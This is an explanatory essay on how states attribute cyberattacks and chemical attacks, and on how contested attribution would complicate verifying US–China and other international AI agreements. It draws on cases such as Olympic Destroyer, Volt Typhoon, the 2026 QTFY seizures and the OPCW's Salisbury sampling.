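# Disputed technical attribution and the verification of international AI agreements

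## What technical attribution is and why AI agreements would depend on it

Technical attribution is the use of physical or digital evidence to identify who carried out an act. Investigators use it to trace computer break-ins, chemical attacks and secret nuclear tests, and governments rely on the results when they accuse one another. Accused governments rarely admit responsibility. An exchange from August 2026 is typical.

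On 26 August the US Department of Justice announced that it and the FBI had seized internet domains used by two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter (*Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms*, 2026). The department alleged that a group known as QTFY, working for a company in Nanjing, had built and run both platforms for the Chinese state. It listed NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate among the victims. The next day Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, accused the United States of "smearing China under the pretext of cybersecurity", according to *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Lin also said that the US National Security Agency had attacked China's National Time Service Center and that the United States had never answered for it.

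### What happened, who did it, and which state answers for it

The American charge bundles together three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that somebody used these platforms to break into American networks. Server logs and recovered software can establish that, sometimes beyond serious doubt. Who physically did it is harder to show, because hackers route their traffic through other people's machines. The Justice Department pointed to QTFY and its employer, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology. FBI Director Kash Patel said that Chinese hackers had used these same tools to hide where their attacks came from.

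Attribution also involves determining which state, if any, is responsible. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, reported from the court documents that QTFY hacks for hire, and that the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese military are among its clients. But a contractor with several customers can also hack on its own initiative, so proof that its staff broke into a network does not prove that a ministry ordered the break-in. The UN's International Law Commission, in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, treats private conduct as a state's own when the people involved act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Payment is evidence of such instructions, direction or control, but does not establish them by itself.

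It is important to keep the three apart because both sides gain from blurring them. The accuser can use solid evidence of the break-in to make a weaker claim about who ordered it seem better supported. The accused can reject everything at once without saying which part is false. In the remarks that Global Times quoted, Lin did not specify whether China disputed the intrusions, the role of the Nanjing company, or the government's link to it. Chemical weapons cases present the same problem, because a soil sample can prove that someone released sarin without identifying whose aircraft dropped it.

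### From evidence to a verdict

When two governments accuse each other, nobody has the job of deciding who is right, but an international agreement can create that job. *Verification* is how the parties to an agreement judge whether the others are complying. A hypothetical AI case is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary of verification.

An agreement might require each party to declare its largest AI training runs, the long computations that build a model from data. If inspectors suspected a data centre of hiding a run, they could copy the machines' records and take the copy away for analysis. They would then need a *chain of custody*, the documented record of who held a sample or file at every moment since its collection. If nobody could account for the copy for one night, the accused state could claim that somebody had altered it, and the inspectors would struggle to prove otherwise.

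Analysts then study the records, and a body designated by the agreement decides whether the evidence meets the *standard of proof*, which is how strong the evidence must be before the body may state a conclusion. International investigations commonly use "reasonable grounds to believe", a much lower standard than the "beyond reasonable doubt" used in criminal courts. If the evidence meets the standard, the body issues a *finding*, a formal statement of what the evidence shows. A finding is not a penalty. Governments still decide how to respond, and they can accept a finding without acting on it.

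*National technical means* are a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites and signals intelligence, which work without inspectors or the monitored state's cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on these tools to verify their 1972 missile agreements and promised not to interfere with each other's. The drawback is that the accuser holds the evidence and usually wants to protect its sources, so it announces its conclusion but withholds much of the material others would need to check it.

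That weakness mattered less in 1972 than it would in an AI agreement. A missile silo sits in the ground on some state's territory, so finding it more or less settles all three questions. AI development is harder to attribute. Its main physical input is *compute*, the processing power used to train or run models, usually counted in arithmetic operations, and developers can rent it across borders. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese customers' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, as AsiaOne noted in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

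If an agreement limited training runs, a company could break the limit through a subsidiary that rented chips in a third country. Satellite images would show a busy data centre, and the machines' records might show a run above the limit. Contracts and customer accounts would be needed to establish whose run it was. The company's home government could truthfully say that nothing had happened on its soil, and it would fall to intelligence services to find out whether that government knew about the run.

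### The rules that states might have to check

No binding, verified AI agreement between rival powers exists as of December 2026, so any account of how one would work is inferred from proposals and from other fields. The proposed rules differ considerably in what a violation would look like, and so in how much attribution they would require.

Limits or declarations for large training runs are the closest relative of classic arms control. A government picks a threshold in operations and then forbids larger runs, or requires notice of them. Domestic law already uses such numbers: the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A run of that size is a physical event, with chips and electricity behind it, and outsiders can try to estimate how big it was:

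operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, would perform about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations in thirty days at 40% of peak speed, and about 7.8 × 10²⁵ at 30%. Under a limit of 10²⁶ operations, only the first run would be a violation. Satellite images cannot distinguish the two runs, so a verifier would need the machines' records or would have to trust the operator's account.

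Required safety tests are a different sort of obligation, under which each state would make its developers check new models for dangerous abilities, such as help with building weapons, before release. A company could violate the requirement by skipping the test, running it on a weaker version of the model, or ignoring the result. Most of the evidence would be in the company's internal documents and test records, which national technical means could reach only through espionage. Identifying the developer would be easy, since its name is on the product, but establishing what it did internally would be hard.

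Violations of bans on certain uses of AI may be even harder to prove. For example, a rule might forbid AI from launching a major military strike without a human decision. The wreckage would look the same whether an officer approved the strike, glanced at a screen for two seconds, or was absent. Proof would have to come from command logs, which any military would be very reluctant to give a rival.

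Incident notification obliges a state to warn others when something goes seriously wrong with an AI system. To prove that a state broke this rule by keeping quiet, the accuser has to show that an incident took place, that the government knew about it in time, and that it was serious enough to fall under the rule. If the agreement doesn't define what counts as serious enough, the accused state can accept all the facts and still claim that the incident did not qualify.

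### Where the diplomacy stands

Incident notification is also the only item on that list where the United States and China have agreed to build something. The two countries held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during their regular trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington days later, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the results in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Item seven sets up a China-U.S. AI Dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, schedules the next exchange for November, and commits both sides to a communication channel for AI incidents. Its three sentences do not mention verification or what happens if one side fails to use the channel.

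The White House published its own version, and ChinaTechNews printed the two together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In the American text the body is the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred name for the technology, while the Chinese text has "AI" throughout. The next exchange is due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said that both sides had agreed to the new name. The disagreement is trivial, but it concerns what the parties agreed to, which is where a charge of non-compliance would have to start.

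The larger gap is that, as Berkowitz noted, it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, EconoTimes's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that there was still no public statement explaining who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. When asked in September whether the bilateral dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, China's foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

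In a speech on the 10th, reported in ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the November meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A duty to test would probably begin with such exchanges, though they fall far short of one.

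Trump and Xi met on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. They talked for an hour, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). In Euronews's summary, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. Xinhua's Russian-language account, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), reports that Xi urged closer contact and coordination to prevent AI risks.

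A day later, only one side made a concrete claim, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how this would work. Such a rule would be a ban on a use of AI, which is the kind of rule outsiders can check least.

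It is less clear what became of the November exchange. The public accounts of Shenzhen describe a leaders' meeting, and do not make clear whether officials held a separate session on testing methods or whether the incident channel is in service. In the same CNBC interview, Bessent also said that hackers use "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks, and that the best defence is American laboratories' lead. His statement about the hackers' use of Chinese models is an attribution claim of the kind that Beijing rejected in August.

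Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to pursue a broader AI agreement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The independent checks come closest to verification, but the plan leaves open who would carry them out and whether Washington and Beijing would let them in. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed robust regulation of any form.

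The diplomacy has produced a channel that sets no threshold and a military understanding that specifies no method, and a compact may follow. If any of these becomes a rule, some government will eventually accuse another of breaking it, and the accused can answer as Lin Jian did in August, in a few sentences and with almost no consequences. This raises the question of what would make a finding of violation hard for a rival to dismiss.

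## How a cyberattack is attributed and how the accused state replies

Governments have accused one another of computer break-ins for decades, so there is a long record of what happens when the evidence is digital and the accused is a powerful state. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan described attribution as a process that reduces uncertainty by degrees, and rejected the common view that nobody can identify an attacker on the internet. Technical analysts reconstruct how the intrusion happened, other analysts work out its purpose, and political leaders judge who was responsible and how much to say in public. How well a government can attribute an attack depends on its skill, the time it has and how much the case matters to it.

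### From the victim's machines to a foreign government

Investigators begin with the computers the intruder broke into. Logs on these machines record which accounts signed in, from which internet addresses, and which commands ran. The disks may still hold the intruder's programs, which analysts identify by a *hash*, a number computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters a single character. Investigators often publish lists of hashes and addresses, called indicators of compromise, so that other organisations can search their own networks for them. An outsider can look up a hash in a public malware library such as VirusTotal and study the file, but can't tell whether it came from the victim's machine or whether the logs are complete. Either a dishonest victim or an intruder with full control of the computer could have rewritten the logs.

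Analysts then compare the malware with earlier samples. Programmers reuse their own code, so an unusual routine that appears in two attacks may point to one author. But they also reuse other people's code. Talos, the security research group of the American company Cisco, warned that two groups may draw on the same public source, and that some attackers copy another group's features to mislead investigators. Outsiders can check this step more easily than the others, because anyone with both samples can repeat the comparison.

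Malware usually receives commands from a server, and somebody had to rent that server and register its domain name. Police with a warrant can get the subscriber's records, and sometimes a copy of the server's data. Careful hackers rent under false names, pay in cryptocurrency and pass their traffic through hacked home routers. Outsiders can scan the server and see its domain records, but not the subscriber's records. A long trail of evidence is harder to fake than a single clue. If one email account turns up in incidents years apart, a forger would have had to start planting it long before anyone made an accusation.

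Working patterns are weaker evidence, but analysts like to use them. In September 2022 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) and the Chinese security company 360 blamed the US National Security Agency (NSA) for an intrusion at Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has ties to the Chinese military. They reported that 98% of the attacks occurred between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. US Eastern time, and that none occurred on Memorial Day or Independence Day. Hackers can work night shifts to imitate another country's office hours, although few groups would do so for years. Unless the victim releases its logs, outsiders can see only the summary.

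This evidence identifies a group, meaning a set of intrusions that seem to involve the same people. Tying the group to a government usually takes secret intelligence. A spy agency might intercept messages between hackers and officials, recruit an insider, or break into the hackers' own computers. The agency then announces its conclusion but withholds most of the evidence to protect its sources. Prosecutors occasionally go further and name individuals. The Justice Department's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* names eight employees of a contractor called i-Soon and two Chinese officials who allegedly directed the hacks. Naming the officials gives the accused state something specific to rebut, but people outside the case still cannot see how the prosecutors know.

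The evidence that outsiders can check best reveals the least about which state was responsible. An attacker who understands this can plant false clues where independent analysts will look first.

### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, as the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware knocked the Games' website offline, so spectators could not print their tickets, and the Wi-Fi failed for reporters at the ceremony. Within days, security companies had found features in the malware, which researchers named Olympic Destroyer, that pointed to hackers from three countries. Talos examined these clues and found that nearly all of them could have an innocent explanation or have been planted to mislead.

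| Feature of the malware | Group it pointed to | Why it proved little |
|---|---|---|
| It looked for a file called evtchk.txt | Lazarus (North Korea) | Researchers had already published similar file names from a Lazarus bank attack |
| It wiped only the first 4,096 bytes of large files | Lazarus | The same published research described this method |
| It shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool | APT3 (China) | That tool derives from Mimikatz, which anyone can download |
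| It generated encryption keys with a function that researchers had seen in only one group's malware | APT10 (China) | No explanation, though a copyist could have had a sample |
| It contained unused fragments from a public copy of the EternalBlue exploit | The makers of NotPetya (Russia) | The fragments did nothing, so they may have been bait |

On 14 February 2018, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* took the sensible interim view that so many small overlaps with unrelated groups might themselves be a sign of a *false flag*, an operation made to look like someone else's work.

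The strongest clue pointed to North Korea. Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component had the same Rich header as a sample from Bluenoroff, an offshoot of Lazarus. A Rich header is a small hidden block near the start of a Windows program, written by Microsoft's linker, the software that assembles the final file. It lists which tools and versions produced the program's parts and how many parts each tool produced, so two different programs should rarely have identical headers. Few people outside malware research know it exists. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, explained on its research blog, Securelist, how its analysts found this clue and then discredited it.

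Kaspersky's analysts leaned towards Lazarus at first, according to the company's *The Olympic False Flag*. Their findings at a hotel in South Korea, where they had access to an infected server, did not fit the group's usual motives and habits, so they went back and checked whether the header matched the file that contained it.

Somebody had copied the header from a North Korean sample and pasted it into the file. The header listed parts from Visual Studio 6, a set of programming tools from 1998, but the file contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces. It also referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out. A program built with the 2010 tools should have had a record of them in its header, and this one had none. When the analysts rebuilt nearly the same program with the 2010 tools, the linker wrote a completely different header.

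A later copy of the wiper had a genuine Rich header. The attack on the hotels took place at about nine in the morning, Greenwich Mean Time, and someone in France uploaded this copy to a public scanning service that afternoon. Its build time was 10:42, and it lacked the earlier version's one-hour delay before shutdown. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers had rushed it out after the first attack and forgotten to add the forgery.

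This was very strong evidence that North Korea had been framed, but it ruled out hardly anyone else. In March 2018 Kaspersky still called the attribution an open question. It noted only that the attackers had used a privacy service and a hosting company that the Russian-speaking group Sofacy had also used. But American intelligence officials had told the Washington Post that Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, carried out the attack and tried to make it look North Korean, CyberScoop reported at the time. The United States made its case publicly in October 2020, when a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455, according to the Justice Department. Britain also condemned the GRU for the attack.

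Two things about this case bear on what a rival might accept. First, Kaspersky, which has its headquarters in Moscow, exposed the disguise of a Russian operation. It published the hashes, so analysts in any country could repeat its steps without having to trust it. Second, the forgery could be useful without fooling the NSA. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argued that such operations aim to weaken public confidence in attribution, and with it the political will to respond. Talos worried that a guilty government could cite an honest analyst's mistaken attribution to support its denial. That did not happen in the Olympic case, but a later case came close.

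### Volt Typhoon

On 24 May 2023 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, published a joint advisory about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that they said China sponsored. Microsoft, which had coined the group's name, published its own analysis the same day. The advisory's main point, which the Justice Department later restated in a court affidavit, was that the group broke into routers in small offices and homes and worked through them, so that its traffic seemed to come from ordinary American addresses. Once inside a network, the hackers mostly "lived off the land", using administrative tools that were already there, such as PowerShell, and little malware of their own.

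The agencies and Microsoft published the group's techniques in detail, along with hashes of the few files it had left behind. They did not publish their reasons for thinking the Chinese state was responsible. This was reasonable in a document meant to help network operators find intruders, but it left the most serious claim without public support.

In December 2023 researchers at Lumen, a large American telecoms company, described a network of hacked routers called the KV botnet. They linked it to Volt Typhoon because the techniques resembled those used in attacks on victims in Guam. On 31 January 2024 the FBI announced that it had removed the malware from hundreds of American routers. The same day, four senior officials testified about Chinese hacking before a committee of the House of Representatives. In February the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that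 the group was positioning itself to disrupt American infrastructure in a crisis or war with China.

China replied in detail in three reports from CVERC, the agency that had accused the NSA of hacking the university. The first, *Volt Typhoon* (2024), appeared on 15 April. It opened with the fair complaint that the Five Eyes agencies and Microsoft had labelled the group state-sponsored "without any attribution details".

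CVERC then offered another culprit, using steps that each looked like ordinary forensic work. Its analysts collected 29 distinct hashes from the two Western publications and found 13 of the files on VirusTotal, which linked them to a handful of internet addresses. They searched for other attacks involving five of those addresses and arrived at a ransomware gang called Dark Power. A report on the gang by the security company ThreatMon seemed to lack a list of addresses, but when CVERC's analysts moved a picture on the back cover, they found all five underneath. They concluded that Volt Typhoon was more likely a criminal group.

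The addresses are the weak step in CVERC's argument. VirusTotal runs files on test computers and lists the addresses that the computer contacts, including those that Windows contacts by itself. The five addresses lie in ranges that belong to Microsoft and two content-delivery companies, Akamai and Edgecast, which Windows machines contact all the time. In CVERC's own table, two of the five appear with all 13 files, as background traffic would. The same method could connect Dark Power to a great deal of other software. A separate observation in the report is stronger. CVERC found no overlap between the indicators in Lumen's botnet research and those that Microsoft and the agencies had published, so the public link between the routers and the intrusions depended on similar technique.

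The rest of the report was about financial motives. CVERC pointed out that the hearing and the FBI's announcement came days before the deadline for the president's budget request, that the request raised civilian cybersecurity spending by 10% to a record $13 billion, and that Microsoft and Lumen had both won large Pentagon contracts in the months before their publications. American agencies and contractors do benefit from a Chinese threat, but they would benefit just as much if the threat were real, so the argument doesn't help establish whether it was.

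CVERC's second report, published in July 2024, again relied on the work of Western companies, and they objected. John Fokker, head of threat intelligence at the security company Trellix, said that CVERC had used a Trellix blog post to support a connection between Dark Power and Volt Typhoon that "our research does not substantiate", according to The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research*. CVERC had also quoted the American security company Mandiant, which had written that it had "not directly observed" Volt Typhoon successfully compromising a network product that CISA had warned the group was exploiting. CVERC presented this as a contradiction between American experts, but Mandiant was only describing the limits of what it had seen itself. Such careful wording is good practice among analysts, but here it gave the accused state a quotation to use.

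ThreatMon had by then removed the disputed addresses from its report. CVERC, citing an anonymous source inside the company, claimed that American intelligence had forced the change. In The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims*, ThreatMon's chief technology officer, Gökhan Yüceler, called this "entirely false and baseless" and said the company had removed the addresses because later analysis suggested they were wrong. Any body that publishes technical findings will need to correct some of them, and a hostile party can present those corrections as evidence of a cover-up, as CVERC did here.

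CVERC's October 2024 report went further. Bloomberg's *Chinese Cyber Agency Rejects US Hacking Claims in New Report* (2024) quoted its claim that more than 50 cybersecurity experts around the world had found the evidence against Beijing insufficient. The Hacker News noted that CVERC did not name them. CVERC also accused the United States of running false-flag operations with a toolkit called Marble, which can hide a program's origins and insert text in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Persian or Arabic. The toolkit is real, and WikiLeaks published its source code in 2017 among files from the CIA. But Marble disguises text inside custom-built malware, and Volt Typhoon was hard to detect because it used so little custom malware. American agencies could use Marble to frame someone, but its existence does not show that they framed China in this case.

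CVERC's explanations are also hard to reconcile. In April it said the intruders were probably criminals whom Washington had mislabelled to win funding. By October it was calling the affair a "political farce" that the American government had written and acted out itself. A defence lawyer who argued both would lose credibility, but CVERC was not in court, and each explanation only had to make some readers doubt the charge.

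In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had acknowledged the campaign at a secret meeting the previous December. *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a passage saying that the Chinese official's remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but that most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan. The Journal's sources were unnamed people on the accusing side interpreting hints, so this is moderate evidence at best. If the American reading is right, though, Beijing had reasons both to hint at responsibility in private and to deny it in public. A threat against infrastructure can deter only people who know where it comes from, and public denial avoids the penalties of an open confession. In that case, no amount of evidence would have changed what China said in public.

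### China's charges against the NSA

China also makes accusations. Bloomberg noted that Chinese officials used to allege American hacking without offering evidence. But in 2022 a Chinese security company began publishing technical claims, including one about an American campaign against computers in 45 countries and regions. The university case followed that September.

The most serious charge so far concerns the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time, on which the country's telephone, power and financial networks depend. On 19 October 2025 the Ministry of State Security said it had solid evidence of an NSA intrusion there. According to the ministry, the NSA began in March 2022 by exploiting a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to steal data from the center's staff. From April 2023 it used stolen passwords to enter the center's computers, and between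 August 2023 and June 2024 it deployed 42 hacking tools against the internal network. Chinese analysts published a technical report on several of the tools and compared one with DanderSpritz, NSA software that leaked in 2017.

Outsiders can test that comparison, but it has the same weakness as the evidence in the Olympic case, because anyone has been able to download DanderSpritz and build on it since the leak. The logs and the staff's phones could settle more, but the Chinese government holds them. No independent investigator has publicly confirmed the NSA's role, and doing so without that evidence would be difficult. The charge is still plausible, since breaking into foreign government networks is part of the NSA's job. The agency usually neither confirms nor denies claims about its operations, and Washington has offered no technical rebuttal, so Lin Jian's complaint that the United States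 has never answered is fair.

Chinese officials accuse the NSA of "pre-positioning" for future sabotage, the word CISA used about Volt Typhoon. In other cases, Chinese authorities have imitated American law enforcement. After the 2025 Asian Winter Games in Harbin, the city's police put three alleged NSA employees on a wanted list. The company 360 told Feng (2026), in *China rejects US cyber smear*, that it had helped trace the attacks in that case to the NSA's hacking unit.

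American officials sometimes acknowledge that the United States spies too. In September 2026, Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026) reported China's response to Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, who had said that Chinese companies in fields such as AI and semiconductors are legitimate targets for espionage. China's commerce ministry called this "bandit logic" and demanded that the spying stop. Such remarks do not prove any particular break-in, but they make it much easier for Beijing to call American accusations hypocritical. The two governments now make the same kinds of claim with the same kinds of evidence. Scholars and companies have proposed an international body to examine such evidence, but none exists.

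### The seizures of August 2026

In its case against QTFY, the group behind the QScan and QTRouter platforms, the US government published much more than the Five Eyes agencies did in 2023. On the day of the seizures, the FBI, the NSA and the military's Cyber National Mission Force released a 36-page advisory, *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026). It lists domain names, file indicators, dates, exploited flaws and organisations that did business with the company behind the group.

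The two platforms worked together. QScan searched the internet for weak points, both in target networks and in devices such as home routers and cameras, and could test them with a library of more than 200 exploits. On a single day in 2024 it processed over two million tasks. (This suggests that totals such as the 270,000 foreign attacks on the Harbin Games, which Chinese authorities have emphasized, mean little.) Hacked devices then became relays for QTRouter, which mixed the hackers' traffic with that of legitimate users. According to The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools*, the FBI disabled both platforms by taking over their domains, which the programmers had written into the software. This is some confirmation that the FBI had identified the right domains, since seizing the wrong ones would not have stopped the tools.

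The evidence that a group in China ran these platforms is good. Investigators traced addresses from a 2019 attack on NASA to locations and email accounts in China. One account, with "qtfy" in its name, received complaints from American victims, including one in August 2020 that read "Attacking healthcare in a pandemic is just wrong." Several of the seized domains contained the group's initials. A forger would have had to maintain all of this for years. Lumen had also been tracking the network separately, for more than 18 months by the time of the seizures, according to The Hacker News (2026). Lumen is a useful second observer, though CVERC had already challenged its independence over its Pentagon contract.

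The evidence linking the hacking to the state is somewhat weaker. The FBI and its partners wrote that the Nanjing company had business relationships with two units of the Ministry of State Security, and that QTFY's members included former soldiers who used their contacts to win work. According to CPO Magazine's *FBI and DOJ Seize PRC-Linked QTFY Hacking Platform*, the claim that the hacking was "on behalf of" China is based on payments from the ministry. The agencies also stated that Chinese government personnel in four places had used QTRouter themselves. As evidence, they cited user-agent strings from Chinese addresses, which are short texts that a program sends to identify itself to a server. These strings can show that the same software was in use in Jilin and Sichuan, but not that government personnel were using it. When they made the claim, the agencies did not explain how they knew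 this, presumably because they relied on intelligence they would rather keep secret.

Some details weaken the American case. QTFY's members bought and sold exploits, and even access to victims' networks, on a freelance market, so a given break-in may have had no government customer. The American documents are inconsistent about the Senate. The U.S. Department of Justice listed it among the victims of the group's intrusions, but the advisory's timeline for March 2026 records a scan and an unsuccessful attempt to get in. The documents also contain clerical errors, such as a table that gives three different Chinese organisations the same Chinese name. These errors are minor, but Western commentators had mocked CVERC in 2024 for calling Northwestern Polytechnical the "Northwestern Pyrotechnical University", and a determined opponent could have used the American errors in the same way.

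Investigators had been following QTFY since 2018. The day after the American statement, Lin Jian complained of smears, said the statement lacked factual evidence and called the United States the world's biggest "hacking and surveillance empire", according to Global Times. In a longer article that night, Feng reported new accusations from an unnamed expert, who said that a group called NightEagle had stolen emails from one Chinese organisation for nearly a year and that another group had got into government offices through the offices' contractors.

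The seizures have not stopped the hacking either. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) counted three Chinese espionage networks that the United States had disrupted since December 2023, and cited Lumen's finding that a sister network of the KV botnet had more than doubled in size since then. On 8 October the Justice Department seized seven more domains, used by tools it linked to another Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group. CircleID's *US Seizes Seven Domains Linked to Alleged Chinese Cyber Espionage Operation* cautioned that nobody had independently established how many networks the hackers had breached.

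### The usual moves in a denial

Florian Egloff, in *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* (2020), studied disputes over three earlier attacks, including NotPetya, and argued that competing accounts leave different audiences with different histories of the same event. Egloff also thought that the public record is skewed, because governments and security companies have political, commercial and legal reasons to expose some attackers and keep quiet about others. CVERC argued similarly when it pointed out that Microsoft's naming scheme had labels for hackers from eight states and none for the Five Eyes. Selective exposure is a good reason to want more investigators from more countries, but it doesn't show that any particular accusation is false.

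In the cases above the accused used a small set of moves, usually several at once:

- Demand the secret evidence. CVERC did this in April 2024, and Lin did it more briefly in August 2026. It works because the complaint is often accurate: the accuser has withheld the part that ties the hackers to a government, and must either expose its sources or go on asking for trust.
- Offer another culprit. This can be a criminal gang, as with Dark Power, or the accuser itself, as with Marble. Since Olympic Destroyer, nobody can dismiss the possibility of a frame-up out of hand. Kaspersky, however, showed a specific forgery in a specific file, and CVERC never produced an equivalent.
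- Accuse the accuser. The Time Service Center now comes up in reply to charges that have nothing to do with it. The move does not deny anything, and it can work even if both accusations are true.
- Question the motive. For Volt Typhoon the alleged motive was money. In July 2026, when the United States and Paraguay complained of Chinese hackers, it was geopolitics, and in Global Times' *China opposes spreading false cybersecurity information for political purposes* (2026) Lin warned other countries against becoming "accomplices" of Washington. That warning was for governments that might be thinking of endorsing the next accusation, and they could act on it without forming any view of the evidence.

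## How a chemical sample becomes accepted evidence

An international body can investigate accusations about chemical weapons on site, but none can examine the machines when one government accuses another of hacking. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, and its 193 member states run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague to check compliance. The OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, follow written rules for taking and testing samples, and nearly every rule addresses an objection that an accused state could raise.

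### One sample from Salisbury

On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. A police officer, Nick Bailey, also fell ill. Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed. Britain blamed Russia, then asked the OPCW to identify the chemical independently.

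An accused state can object that its accuser supplied the evidence, so the OPCW sent its own team. OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at Its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018) reports that the full team arrived on 21 March, took samples where the poison had reportedly reached two of the victims, and collected blood from all three. OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) records that the team checked the patients' identities against official photo identification before taking blood. The team also obtained portions of the samples that British authorities had collected earlier, to compare the British results with its own. The treaty's rules on *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons* also allow investigators to sample unaffected ground nearby. If the same compound turns up there, it may be ordinary pollution or occur naturally.

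The team sealed its samples and had them in the OPCW's own laboratory, near The Hague, by 23 March. Investigators use seals and a custody record to rebut claims that somebody swapped or spiked a sample on the way. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Procedures for sample collection, handling, storage, transport, and analysis* tells investigators to start the record at sampling and keep it until the sample is destroyed. The convention gives the OPCW's Director-General primary responsibility for the samples' integrity, so one named person is accountable for any gap. But the record covers only what happens after collection, so no later step could make up for the 17 days in which Britain controlled the sites and the hospital before the full team arrived.

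Next the OPCW's chemists split each sample while a British expert watched, and gave Britain a portion. According to the OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*, a standard sample is split into eight portions: one for the inspected state, two for tests on site and five for laboratories elsewhere. A state that suspects the laboratories of inventing a result can test its own portion, and if its result differs, another laboratory can test one of the remaining portions. But this rule protects the state where inspectors work, which at Salisbury was Britain, the accuser, so Russia received no portion.

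A laboratory's expectations can also bias its results. *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory* (Bekiroğlu Ataş, 2024), written by the head of Türkiye's designated laboratory, describes a precaution against this. The OPCW sends the real sample under a new code, along with a *control*, to which it has added a known chemical, and a *blank*, which should contain nothing of interest. These are also coded. A laboratory that misses the chemical in the control isn't sensitive enough. One that reports a chemical weapon in the blank has contaminated its equipment or made a mistake. These blind controls led to a strange argument in the Salisbury case.

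At least two designated laboratories must then analyse any sample that leaves the site, which guards against one laboratory's error or bias. For Salisbury the OPCW used two laboratories for the environmental samples and two for the blood. The laboratories mainly use gas chromatography–mass spectrometry, which separates a mixture into its components, then breaks each component into fragments and measures the fragments' masses. Analysts compare the resulting pattern with a reference library. The OPCW's library covered about 5,000 compounds, but the Salisbury agent was apparently not among them, since the Director-General proposed adding it afterwards.

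Finally, the Secretariat writes a report. After an ordinary inspection, it must describe the laboratories' equipment and methods, and the inspected state can attach its comments. After an investigation of alleged use, it must also include any clue to the weapon's origin, such as impurities in the sample. These duties make it harder for the Secretariat to hide an inconvenient result. The Salisbury visit fell under a different provision, on technical assistance, under which the requesting state decides whether other governments may read the report. Britain let all of them read it, and the OPCW published a summary.

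### Who tests the testers

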